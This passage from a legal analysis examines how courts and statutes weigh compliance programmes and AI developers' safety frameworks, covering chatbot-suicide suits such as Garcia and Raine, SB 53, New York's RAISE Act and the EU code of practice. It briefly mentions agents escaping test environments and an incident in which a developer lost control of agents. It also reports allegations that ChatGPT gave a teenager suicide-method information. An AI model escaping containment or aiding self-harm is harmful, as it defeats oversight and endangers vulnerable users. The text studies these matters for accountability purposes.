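Deference became more common over time. In federal trial courts it appeared in 20 to 30 per cent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35 per cent by 1999. The researchers found none in the appeal courts before 1980, but by the mid-1990s it appeared in almost 30 per cent of their opinions. Judges were most likely to defer when the employee had little power and when they had to rule on something hard to observe, such as an employer's motive.

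Krieger and colleagues also found that, for each structure a judge deferred to, the employee's odds of winning anything were about a third as high. For an employee with the sample's average chance of 43 per cent, that would mean a fall to about 20 per cent. The odds were only slightly lower still when the judge had examined the structure and found it adequate.

These figures do not show that deference caused the losses. A judge may decide that a claim is weak and then mention the employer's policy to make the opinion more persuasive. The researchers accept that they cannot see how judges reasoned. They found the same pattern in opinions by the same judge, which suggests that it does not arise because some judges favour employers. They also found it in rulings on employers' motions to end a case before trial, when a judge is supposed to draw inferences in the employee's favour. They doubt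 that judges would knowingly break that rule to justify a decision already made. This seems rather trusting, since a judge who wants to dispose of a weak case has a motive to cite the policy at that stage.

A bigger limitation is that nobody checked whether the policies worked, so the study shows that judges did not ask but does not show that they got the answer wrong. Some of the policies may have been good. In other cases the employee's lawyer may never have challenged the policy, and the employee had the burden of proving discrimination. The sample also contains only written opinions, and most disputes end without one. It stops about 18 months after *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, too early to show whether those decisions led judges to look harder.

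Still, the coding was conservative, and a 2013 experiment by Kaiser and colleagues, cited in the follow-up, makes the explanation more plausible. White people and men who read that an imaginary company had diversity programmes judged it fairer to women and minorities, even when the facts showed that it had disadvantaged them. A judge could easily react the same way to a 60-page AI safety framework with risk levels and a review board.

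### How prosecutors and sentencing judges look behind a policy

American criminal law can hold a company responsible for a crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the company had forbidden it. A compliance programme is therefore seldom a defence, but prosecutors may decide not to bring charges because of it. In 2012 the Justice Department prosecuted Garth Peterson, a Morgan Stanley managing director who had evaded the bank's controls to enrich himself and a Chinese official. It declined to prosecute the bank, which had trained Peterson on anti-corruption law seven times and reminded him about it at least 35 times.

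The department's guidance, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, tells prosecutors to ask whether a programme is well designed, whether the company applies it earnestly and in good faith, with enough resources and authority for it to function, and whether it works in practice. The September 2024 version also tells them to compare the technology a company uses to find business opportunities with the technology it uses to detect risks. Prosecutors assess the programme as it was at the time of the crime and as it is when they decide whether to charge, so a company can get credit for improvements it made after the crime.

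Section 8B2.1 of the federal Sentencing Guidelines gives judges similar criteria. A company must use due diligence to prevent and detect crime and must promote a law-abiding culture. It needs written standards, board oversight, and someone to run the programme day to day with adequate resources and direct access to the board. It must also train its staff, audit the programme, let people report problems without fear of retaliation, discipline offenders, respond to violations and periodically reassess its risks. Failing to prevent the crime at issue does not necessarily mean that the programme was ineffective.

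Suppose a developer's sales staff defraud customers by inventing results from outside safety tests, and the Guidelines give a base fine of $10 million. The judge calculates a culpability score, which starts at 5 and determines the minimum and maximum multipliers for the base fine. An effective programme takes 3 points off the score.

| Culpability score | Multipliers | Fine range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 to 2.0 | $10 million to $20 million |
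| 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $4 million to $8 million |

The highest fine in the range with the credit is lower than the lowest fine without it. Judges must calculate the range but may depart from it. Other facts also change the score, including whether the company cooperated and whether senior managers took part in the offence.

The credit is hard to get. A company loses it by unreasonably delaying a report to the authorities after discovering the crime, and usually loses it if a senior executive took part in the crime or deliberately ignored it. The U.S. Sentencing Commission reported in 2022 that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since 1992 had received the credit. Most of the others had no compliance programme. Companies with good programmes may also avoid conviction, as Morgan Stanley did, so the figure reflects who gets convicted more than how many programmes work. For a large AI developer,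 whether prosecutors bring charges probably matters more than the fine multiplier.

### Krawiec's objection

Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that the law should be far more sceptical of these programmes. She found little evidence that they reduced misconduct, and thought many served mainly to improve a company's image and lower its liability. Lawyers and consultants who sell compliance services also have an interest in persuading courts that the services work.

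Her argument depends on how hard it is for outsiders to tell a good programme from a cosmetic one. Suppose real monitoring costs a company $20 million a year and also stops some profitable misconduct, while a handbook and a training video cost $1 million and stop nothing. If a court gives both the same credit, a company that cares only about money will choose the handbook and video. Misconduct then rises because the credit has lowered the penalty, and more money goes to programmes that don't work. The employment opinions suggest that judges do sometimes give credit for programmes like these.

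One reply is that even an imperfect programme deters some people. An employee who has taken the training finds it harder to plead ignorance and may worry that a colleague will use the hotline. How much a programme deters depends on its design. Research by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, which Krieger and colleagues cite, found that plans with tangible goals for which the employer was held accountable increased the number of women and minorities in management, while diversity training and networking programmes did little.

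In 1994, Jennifer Arlen, another law professor, had offered a different reason for giving companies some credit. Monitoring staff brings more crimes to light, so a company that pays the full penalty for each one can end up paying more if it monitors. A reduced penalty can restore the incentive to monitor.

Arlen's point justifies reducing punishment for companies that find and report their own offences, but not for those that merely have a written programme. Krawiec's objection is also stronger where credit for a programme removes liability altogether. If a judge mistakes a paper programme for a real one, the employee loses punitive damages but keeps her compensation under *Kolstad*, whereas under *Faragher* she gets nothing. Courts can therefore be more generous about good faith when only punishment is at stake.

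### Asking the three questions about an AI safety framework

The Justice Department wrote its questions for programmes that prevent crime, and most of what an AI safety framework covers is not criminal. A filter that blocks help with biological weapons would earn a developer no credit in a case about faked test results. But a jury considering punitive damages or a judge setting a civil penalty could use the same questions equally well, and most of the answers would be in records the developer already keeps.

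A framework is well designed if it addresses the dangers the developer had reason to expect. The relevant records are the developer's risk assessments, incident reports, and successive drafts of the framework, with comments. If the incident reports show agents repeatedly escaping from test environments and the framework never mentions containment, the design is poor. The drafts would also show why the developer changed a threshold. A note that new tests had proved the old threshold too cautious is much better for the developer than a note that the next model would have crossed it.

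To judge whether a safety programme had enough resources and authority, a court would want budgets, staffing figures, the allocation of computing power, and minutes showing what happened when the safety team objected to a release. At OpenAI, that would include the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and the leadership's response to each one. An occasional rejection proves little, because an adviser can be too cautious. But if the leadership rejected every recommendation that would have delayed a release, the group had no real authority. Bonus criteria would also show whether managers lost money by waiting for tests to finish. The staffing in the earlier example would be inadequate, because three employees required to read 40,000 flagged conversations in an eight-hour day would each have about two seconds per conversation.

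A court should ask whether the framework works in practice, a question the judges in the employment study often skipped. The best evidence is a log of when each alert went out, when somebody looked at it and what they did. With that log, OpenAI could show how often its staff met the 30-minute target for ruling out a false alarm, and whether they paused the activity when they missed it. The court should also ask for a list of exceptions to the framework and who approved them, the results of surprise tests of the monitoring, and records of when engineers repaired the gaps those tests found. A developer that cannot produce any of these may have adopted its framework sincerely, but it cannot know whether anyone followed it.

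## Chatbot injury suits: how the developer's own safeguards are used

Families suing chatbot companies are already fighting over this kind of record, including successive versions of a company's rules, monitoring scores and test schedules. Courts have ruled on very few of these disputes. Most of the public evidence consists of unproven allegations and press reports of the developers' replies.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

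Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he started using Character A.I. in April 2023. The app let users talk to chatbots playing characters, and he mostly talked to ones based on *Game of Thrones*. According to Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida.

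Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's case go ahead in her *Order* (2025). The defendants had asked her to dismiss it at the outset, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. A developer usually can't win at this stage by producing evidence of good safeguards, and her ruling dealt with the safeguards that were allegedly missing.

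Those gaps helped Garcia show that the app was a product. The defendants argued that it was a service, and courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products. But Garcia had also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages or let them report problems or exclude indecent content. Conway held that the product claims could proceed as far as they arose from defects in the app, rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

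Garcia's negligence claim required her to show that the defendants owed a duty of care. Conway found no authority for Garcia's argument that control over the app created the kind of duty a hospital owes a patient in its custody. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it, and Conway found the complaint "replete with allegations" that the defendants knew the dangers. Some of the paragraphs Conway cited describe warnings by employees at Google, where the founders had worked on an earlier chatbot model called LaMDA. The employees worried that users would read too much meaning into a model's words, and Google had refused to release LaMDA to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. Garcia could thus use Google's internal caution to help plead what its former engineers knew when they launched a similar product elsewhere.

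The defendants also challenged the failure-to-warn claim because Garcia had not alleged that she used parental restrictions or routinely read software warnings. Conway knew of no authority requiring Garcia to allege this. The argument could have helped the defendants more at trial, because in Florida a claimant who ignored a product's warning label cannot blame the injury on an inadequate warning.

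MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reports that Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether age checks would have made a difference. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman suggested that early wins like this one might give claimants false hope. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it shows how a claimant can survive a motion to dismiss by focusing on missing protections rather than on what a chatbot said.

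### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. He had started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024, and he died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. The family expanded its allegations in October 2025 in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, which alleges that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, became Adam's closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods and offered to draft a note to his parents.

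OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the original complaint had quoted his chats selectively and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only some of them sealed. Both sides' descriptions of the conversations are advocacy until a jury sees them in full.

### The changing rules on self-harm

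The family relies heavily on OpenAI's published instructions for ChatGPT's behaviour, now called the Model Spec. In the July 2022 version, OpenAI told the model to refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm" with a reply such as "I can't answer that."

OpenAI replaced this version in May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o. The new instructions told the model to give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources, and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it in a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

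The family uses this history first to show that a safer design was feasible, since OpenAI could hardly call a refusal rule impracticable after using one for almost two years. The family also uses the changes to argue for punitive damages, alleging that OpenAI made them to keep users engaged. In *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint, the family's side says this allegation turns a case about reckless indifference into one about intentional misconduct. TIME reported that the family's lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. That is roughly the test for punitive damages, but the family can win compensation under strict liability without meeting it.

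OpenAI can point out in its defense that the May 2024 rules also said the model must not encourage self-harm, as TIME notes. The 2022 rule may have been narrower than the family claims, since a teenager who says he feels suicidal is not obviously asking for content that promotes suicide. OpenAI could also argue that a flat refusal leaves a desperate person alone. The family can reply with a September 2025 open letter in which a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT immediately tell suicidal users that it is not human and direct them to someone they trust or a crisis line. This proposal differs from both of OpenAI's approaches, so the jury might decide that neither was good enough.

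Causation is harder to judge. The family says Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April, and blames the February revision for the increase. The timing fits, but a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have used ChatGPT more under either set of rules. Adam's use before and after the May 2024 change can't be compared, because he became a regular user after it.

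### The flagged messages

OpenAI's moderation software scores messages for signs of self-harm. According to the family, it flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16. Yet no system ended a conversation or notified his parents.

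The family uses these numbers as evidence that OpenAI knew Adam was in danger and could have stepped in. OpenAI could respond that 196 of the flags had a confidence of 50 per cent or less, and that a company with hundreds of millions of users can't treat every weak signal as an emergency. That is a fair answer about any single message, but it is much less convincing when 23 strong signals came from the same 16-year-old.

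The family also says that the software gave Adam's last photograph, which showed his preparations, a self-harm score of zero. That score helps the family show that the safeguard failed, and it undercuts the accuracy of up to 99.8 per cent that, according to the complaint, OpenAI claimed in its documentation. But the score may help OpenAI on the question of what the company knew that night.

The scores may prove more about OpenAI's knowledge if someone at the company saw them or had arranged for someone to see them. The judge in the *Bouck* advertising case would not let Meta deny knowledge merely because a program had done the first check, but no court has applied that reasoning to a case involving a suicidal user.

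### Refusals of other requests

The family argues that OpenAI already had the technology to stop dangerous conversations, because ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted text. It declined a request for the full text of a recent book about OpenAI, and it also refused to make Adam an image of a famous public figure. Like the stability control on Toyota's other vehicles in *Kim*, these refusals are evidence that the maker could have added the missing protection.

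The comparison is limited because recognising a request for an entire book is easier than telling a suicidal student from one writing an essay about suicide. Mistakes also matter more in conversations about suicide, since blocking the wrong one might cut somebody off from help. OpenAI would have more trouble with this argument if the jury accepts that Adam uploaded photographs of his own injuries, because from then on it would have been clear that his interest was not academic.

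### A week of testing

According to the family, Altman brought GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May 2024 to beat a Google event by a day. They also allege that this compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time to look for dangerous behaviour. The complaint relies partly on press reports for these claims, so the family will need documents or witnesses to prove them at trial.

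The allegation is meant to show carelessness. Naming Altman also helps the family's claim for punitive damages, because a chief executive is clearly senior enough to make the company liable for them.

OpenAI answers that GPT-4o passed its mental health testing. The family replies that the tests were the wrong kind, citing the August 2025 system card for GPT-5, a later model. GPT-4o had a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions on tests that used a single prompt, but its score fell to 73.5 per cent when OpenAI tested it in conversations with several exchanges. The second figure is more relevant because Adam's conversations were long.

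On the day the family sued, OpenAI also published a post acknowledging that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows longer. The rules on later repairs probably wouldn't keep either document out of evidence, since neither is a repair. But both appeared in August 2025, roughly four months after Adam's death, and OpenAI wrote only that it had "learned over time" about the weakness. The family must therefore still prove what the company knew, or should have found out, before April 2025.

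Longer testing would not necessarily have helped. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deals mainly with catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons, and another two months of those tests might have revealed nothing about the risks to a lonely teenager. The family's best argument is therefore that OpenAI should have tested long conversations. Trying a few hundred would not have been an unusual precaution for a product designed to hold them.

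### More than 100 referrals

The main safeguard OpenAI cites in its defence is ChatGPT's advice to seek help. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company said in its formal answer that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown significant risk factors for self-harm for several years before he used the product. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, according to OpenAI, Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted.

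OpenAI can use the referrals to show that it took care, and to argue that it didn't cause the death because ChatGPT repeatedly directed the user to help. But each referral also suggests that the model had detected a crisis. The family argues that messages about crisis lines gave a false impression of safety while the conversation continued, and that ChatGPT often gave no warning.

Jurors can learn rather little from a total of 100 referrals. By the family's count, ChatGPT itself mentioned suicide 1,275 times. Jurors will need to see what followed each referral. Giving a crisis number and then changing the subject is a working safeguard, even if it fails in the end, but a referral was closer to a disclaimer if the next message answered Adam's question about a method.

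OpenAI also relies on its usage rules. According to Gizmodo, the company says that Adam needed a parent's permission to use ChatGPT, and that he broke rules against using it for self-harm or bypassing its protections. In California, a jury can reduce damages for a user's own fault, but makers must also allow for foreseeable misuse. Terms of use are very unlikely to deter a suicidal 16-year-old. If OpenAI's software recorded his age and flagged his messages, the company could also have detected that he was breaking the rules.

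### Where the case stands

Nobody has yet decided what any of these safeguards proves. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy combined *Raine* with 11 other ChatGPT cases on 3 February. He recommended San Francisco as the site and paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over. The Raines had opposed combining the cases, while OpenAI had supported it. The order did not address the merits.

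At the start of December 2026, *Raine* was still part of that litigation and had no reported verdict. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy organisation, filed four more suits with other lawyers in October and expects them to join the same group of cases. State attorneys general are making some of the same allegations in their own courts.

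### What the later suits add

In *Shamblin v. OpenAI* (November 2025), the parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Protections that apply only to teenagers would not have covered him. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that only two of the eight cases described in the coordination motion involve minors. In the other six, a teenage version of ChatGPT matters mainly as evidence of a design that OpenAI could have given to everyone.

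Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) adds a claim for negligent undertaking, the theory that a voluntary safeguard created a duty of its own, to the usual product and negligence claims. This theory would be difficult to apply to the moderation scores in *Raine* because Adam's parents say they had no idea what he was discussing with ChatGPT, so they can hardly have relied on OpenAI to watch over him.

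In a Florida case, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which her husband died. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If the court lets the case proceed, her lawyers will want to know whether OpenAI's monitoring software flagged the gunman's conversations, because a flag would badly weaken the company's argument that it could not have known his plans. Without a flag, they could still argue, as Garcia did, that the company knew about the general danger when it released the product.

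### Parental controls and age checks

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a few weeks after the Raines sued. Parents can link their account to their teenager's and restrict some features. The company has since added software that estimates users' ages, and in August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens. Character Technologies went further in late 2025 by barring users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

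The Raines call OpenAI's controls superficial. They point out that parents must find the controls and switch them on, and that a *Washington Post* reporter bypassed them within minutes. They also allege that the controls do not alert parents when a child discusses suicide, although OpenAI said when it launched them that it would notify parents if it detected signs of acute distress.

The controls are a later safety measure and Adam's case is in a California state court, so the family can use them to prove a defect under *Ault*, but not to prove negligence. The Raines are bringing both kinds of claim, so a judge may have to tell jurors to consider the controls on one and ignore them on the other. The more the family proves that the controls don't work, the harder it also becomes to argue that they would have saved Adam. This may be one reason the family puts so much more weight on the old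 refusal rule.

The limits on evidence of later safety measures do not apply if a teenager is hurt after the controls arrive. The date of the injury will therefore matter in cases like the one Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October over the death of a 15-year-old. Suppose another 15-year-old is harmed in November 2026. If the age software had classed her as an adult, her family would ask how often it makes that mistake and whether OpenAI had chosen a lenient setting to avoid annoying adults. If it had correctly classed her as a child, the dispute would be over whether the teenage protections worked.

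OpenAI could ask why her parents never linked their accounts. The defendants in *Garcia* tried this argument too early, and it will sound better now that parents have a setting to switch on. It will still be unappealing if the company made that setting hard to find.

Parents who did link their accounts may have a stronger claim than the Raines. A mother who expects an alert if her son is in danger may stop checking his phone. If OpenAI detects the danger but sends no alert, she can show the reliance that most claims for negligent undertaking lack. OpenAI would face a greater risk of liability to her family than to one it had promised nothing, but many other parents would have received an alert in time.

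### What courts have decided so far

Two rulings come closest to deciding how a chatbot developer's safeguards affect its liability. In *Garcia*, the judge had to assume the alleged facts were true, and treated missing protections as possible design defects. In *Walters*, a Georgia court counted OpenAI's warnings and its work on reducing errors in its favor, but that case concerned defamation, not a death. The table sets out the main arguments. Those marked "possible" are arguments the developer could make on the facts alleged. The claimants' arguments all rest on allegations.

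| Safeguard | Claimants' use | Developer's use | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on self-harm (*Raine*) | OpenAI had a stricter rule and deliberately dropped it | Possible: the new rules still barred encouraging self-harm and offered crisis resources | None |
| Automatic flags (*Raine*) | OpenAI knew of the danger and could have stepped in | Possible: many scores were low, and the last image scored zero | None |
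| Refusals of other requests (*Raine*) | Ending the conversation was feasible | Possible: copyright requests are easier to recognise | None |
| Testing before release (*Raine*) | OpenAI rushed it and ignored long conversations | GPT-4o passed its mental health tests | None |
| Crisis referrals (*Raine*) | ChatGPT recognised a crisis and carried on | OpenAI took care and did not cause the death | None |
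| Usage rules (*Raine*) | Possible: OpenAI did not enforce them | Adam broke them | None |
| Google staff's warnings about LaMDA (*Garcia*) | The founders knew the risks | None recorded in the ruling | Allegations of known risk were enough to plead a duty |
| Age checks and reporting tools (*Garcia*) | Leaving them out was a design defect | The app was a service, not a product | Product claims could proceed; the case then settled |
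| Parental controls added later (*Raine*) | They came too late and are easy to bypass | Possible: they show continuing improvement | None |

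## Statutes that give voluntary frameworks legal force

The Raines can use OpenAI's old rules on self-harm as evidence, but they still need a negligence or product liability claim. Some legislatures have gone further and made it unlawful for the largest developers to violate their own safety frameworks for the gravest dangers. Other laws reward firms for following standards that others wrote.

### California's SB 53

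California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The office of Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said in a State Senate press release that it "codifies these voluntary commitments" by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

California's SB 53, as enacted, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

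A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The definition does not cover a chatbot that encourages one teenager to harm himself.

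The framework must address ten subjects, including danger thresholds, protections, outside testing and the risks of using models internally. The developer decides what to write about each. For example, the developer must describe its approach to outside testing, but the statute sets no minimum amount of testing.

With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

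A large developer violates SB 53 if it fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance, or fails to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. Lawmakers reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the new maximum is 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

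Complying with SB 53 does not protect a developer from other claims, because its duties add to those under existing law. A violation, however, might help a plaintiff. California courts presume negligence when a defendant's violation of a statute causes the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. In the hospital example, the patient could argue that the developer violated SB 53 by skipping the four weeks of outside testing in its framework. If a court agreed, the developer would have to rebut a presumption of negligence, whereas breaking an internal rule is usually just one piece of evidence of negligence. The developer would reply that SB 53 is about disasters with more than 50 casualties. That is a good answer unless the criminal attacked many hospitals at once.

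### The first alleged breach

The first public accusation that a company had violated the law came about a month after it took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that the framework required safeguards to keep such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

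OpenAI answered that it needed these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not shown this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

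If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI's good faith may not be a defense. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no similar exception for failing to follow a framework. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule for unclear frameworks, but it needs one, because otherwise a developer can benefit from its own bad drafting.

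Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. He said a developer can "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of its choice, provided it follows the plan and is honest about it.

### Changing the rule instead of breaking it

A developer can also change the plan, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Suppose the developer in the hospital example is running late. On Monday it replaces "four weeks of testing by an outside team" with "testing as appropriate", and on Tuesday it releases the model. Three weeks later it posts the new wording and explains that the old test was outdated. It appears to have complied with SB 53, because the statute doesn't require the justification to be convincing.

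The developer would still face some consequences. Journalists and customers could read the explanation, and a plaintiff could use the old wording to show that a four-week test was feasible. If the developer had told customers that it always ran the test, it might also have deceived them. But the attorney general could not seek a penalty under SB 53 merely because the new framework was weaker.

There is a reasonable case for letting firms revise their frameworks, because a framework that could never change would soon be out of date. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a response to a dilemma in which legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they wait. Developers have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices but requires them to disclose evidence that legislators can use later.

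That case depends on somebody checking what developers disclose. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation, but a developer whose staff keep quiet could leave its framework largely unused without anyone outside noticing.

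The Hugging Face attack exposed a different gap in SB 53, which treats a developer's loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death, bodily injury or harm on the catastrophic scale. Lawmakers had narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. The agents injured nobody, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. In August the company asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might also create an obstacle for OpenAI's competitors.

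When California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November, he accused the company of breaking its own policies, but the caption of his complaint cited unfair competition and nuisance law rather than SB 53. The older laws probably fit better because neither has SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer can have violated it yet. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a standard the developer did not write. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the Act close to SB 53.

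Large developers, again those with revenue above $500 million, must now implement, publish and adhere to their own frameworks, according to Davis Polk. A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million, as in California, but each later one up to $3 million, according to Hochul's announcement of the agreed law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services gets broad powers to make rules and enforce the Act. This is the most promising difference from California, because the department might use those powers to specify what an adequate framework contains.

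In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact an AI safety law of this kind and the first to require an annual independent audit of a developer's compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The framework and audit duties start in January 2028. Greenberg Traurig explains that auditors must have expertise in frontier safety and no financial conflicts of interest, and that the developer must publish a summary of their findings and a redacted report. Wilson Sonsini adds that auditors must see unredacted versions of the developer's published documents.

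According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the audits test whether companies comply with their own standards. They are therefore poor at catching weak promises that a company keeps. An auditor should notice if a developer promised four weeks of outside testing and ran none, but would have much less to say if the framework promised only "testing as appropriate".

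### Credit for following a recognised standard

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 addresses this weakness by limiting the firm's choice of content. If hackers steal customers' data, the customers may sue the firm for failing to take reasonable security measures. The Act gives the firm a complete defence to such a tort claim if it created, maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The listed frameworks include several from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and the ISO 27000 family of international standards.

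The company has to prove its defence in court, so written policies that nobody followed should not be enough. The Act also takes account of the company's size and resources and the sensitivity of its data. A company without a programme is not negligent for that reason alone, because legislators meant the Act as an incentive, not a minimum standard. Connecticut's more cautious 2021 version protects a company with a similar programme only from punitive damages, so customers can still recover their losses.

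Texas borrowed some of this approach for AI, but its defence covers much less. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits a short list of practices, such as developing an AI system with the intention of encouraging self-harm. A developer has a defence if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways, including adversarial testing. Discovery through an internal review also counts, but only if the developer substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or a similar recognised framework. Following NIST's guidance is therefore not enough unless the review also found the violation.

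Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the Act, and the defence does not apply to a family's negligence suit. The defence would also be fairly easy to satisfy on paper. NIST's profile suggests actions for identifying, measuring and managing risks, but it has no pass mark, and NIST does not certify anyone. A developer could document an orderly process for measuring self-harm risk and then accept a very high level of it. The attorney general would have to argue that this was not substantial compliance.

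Colorado's AI Act of 2024 set stricter conditions for the same kind of credit. It required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care against discrimination in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. A developer that met the statute's specific requirements got a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which the court had to accept unless the state proved otherwise. A firm also had a defence if it both found and cured a violation and was otherwise following NIST's AI framework or an equivalent. Lawmakers postponed the Act in 2025 and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law on automated decisions, which begins in January 2027. The new law has no general duty of care, so the presumption no longer applies.

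### The European presumption and the code of practice

The European Union has the most developed system. Under Article 40 of its AI Act, a developer that conforms to a "harmonised standard" is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request, and the presumption begins once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A regulator that thinks the developer has still broken the law must show why.

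Until a harmonised standard covers a general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude, its developer can rely on a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code gives the developer an accepted way to demonstrate compliance, but it does not create the Article 40 presumption. A company that does not sign, as Meta chose not to when the code appeared, must use other adequate means to show that it complies. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, which can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

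A signatory with one of the most capable models must write a safety framework, as it would in California, but the code has more detailed requirements for the contents. The developer must assess four specified risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also set criteria for deciding when a risk is acceptable and give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing models itself and ordering changes.

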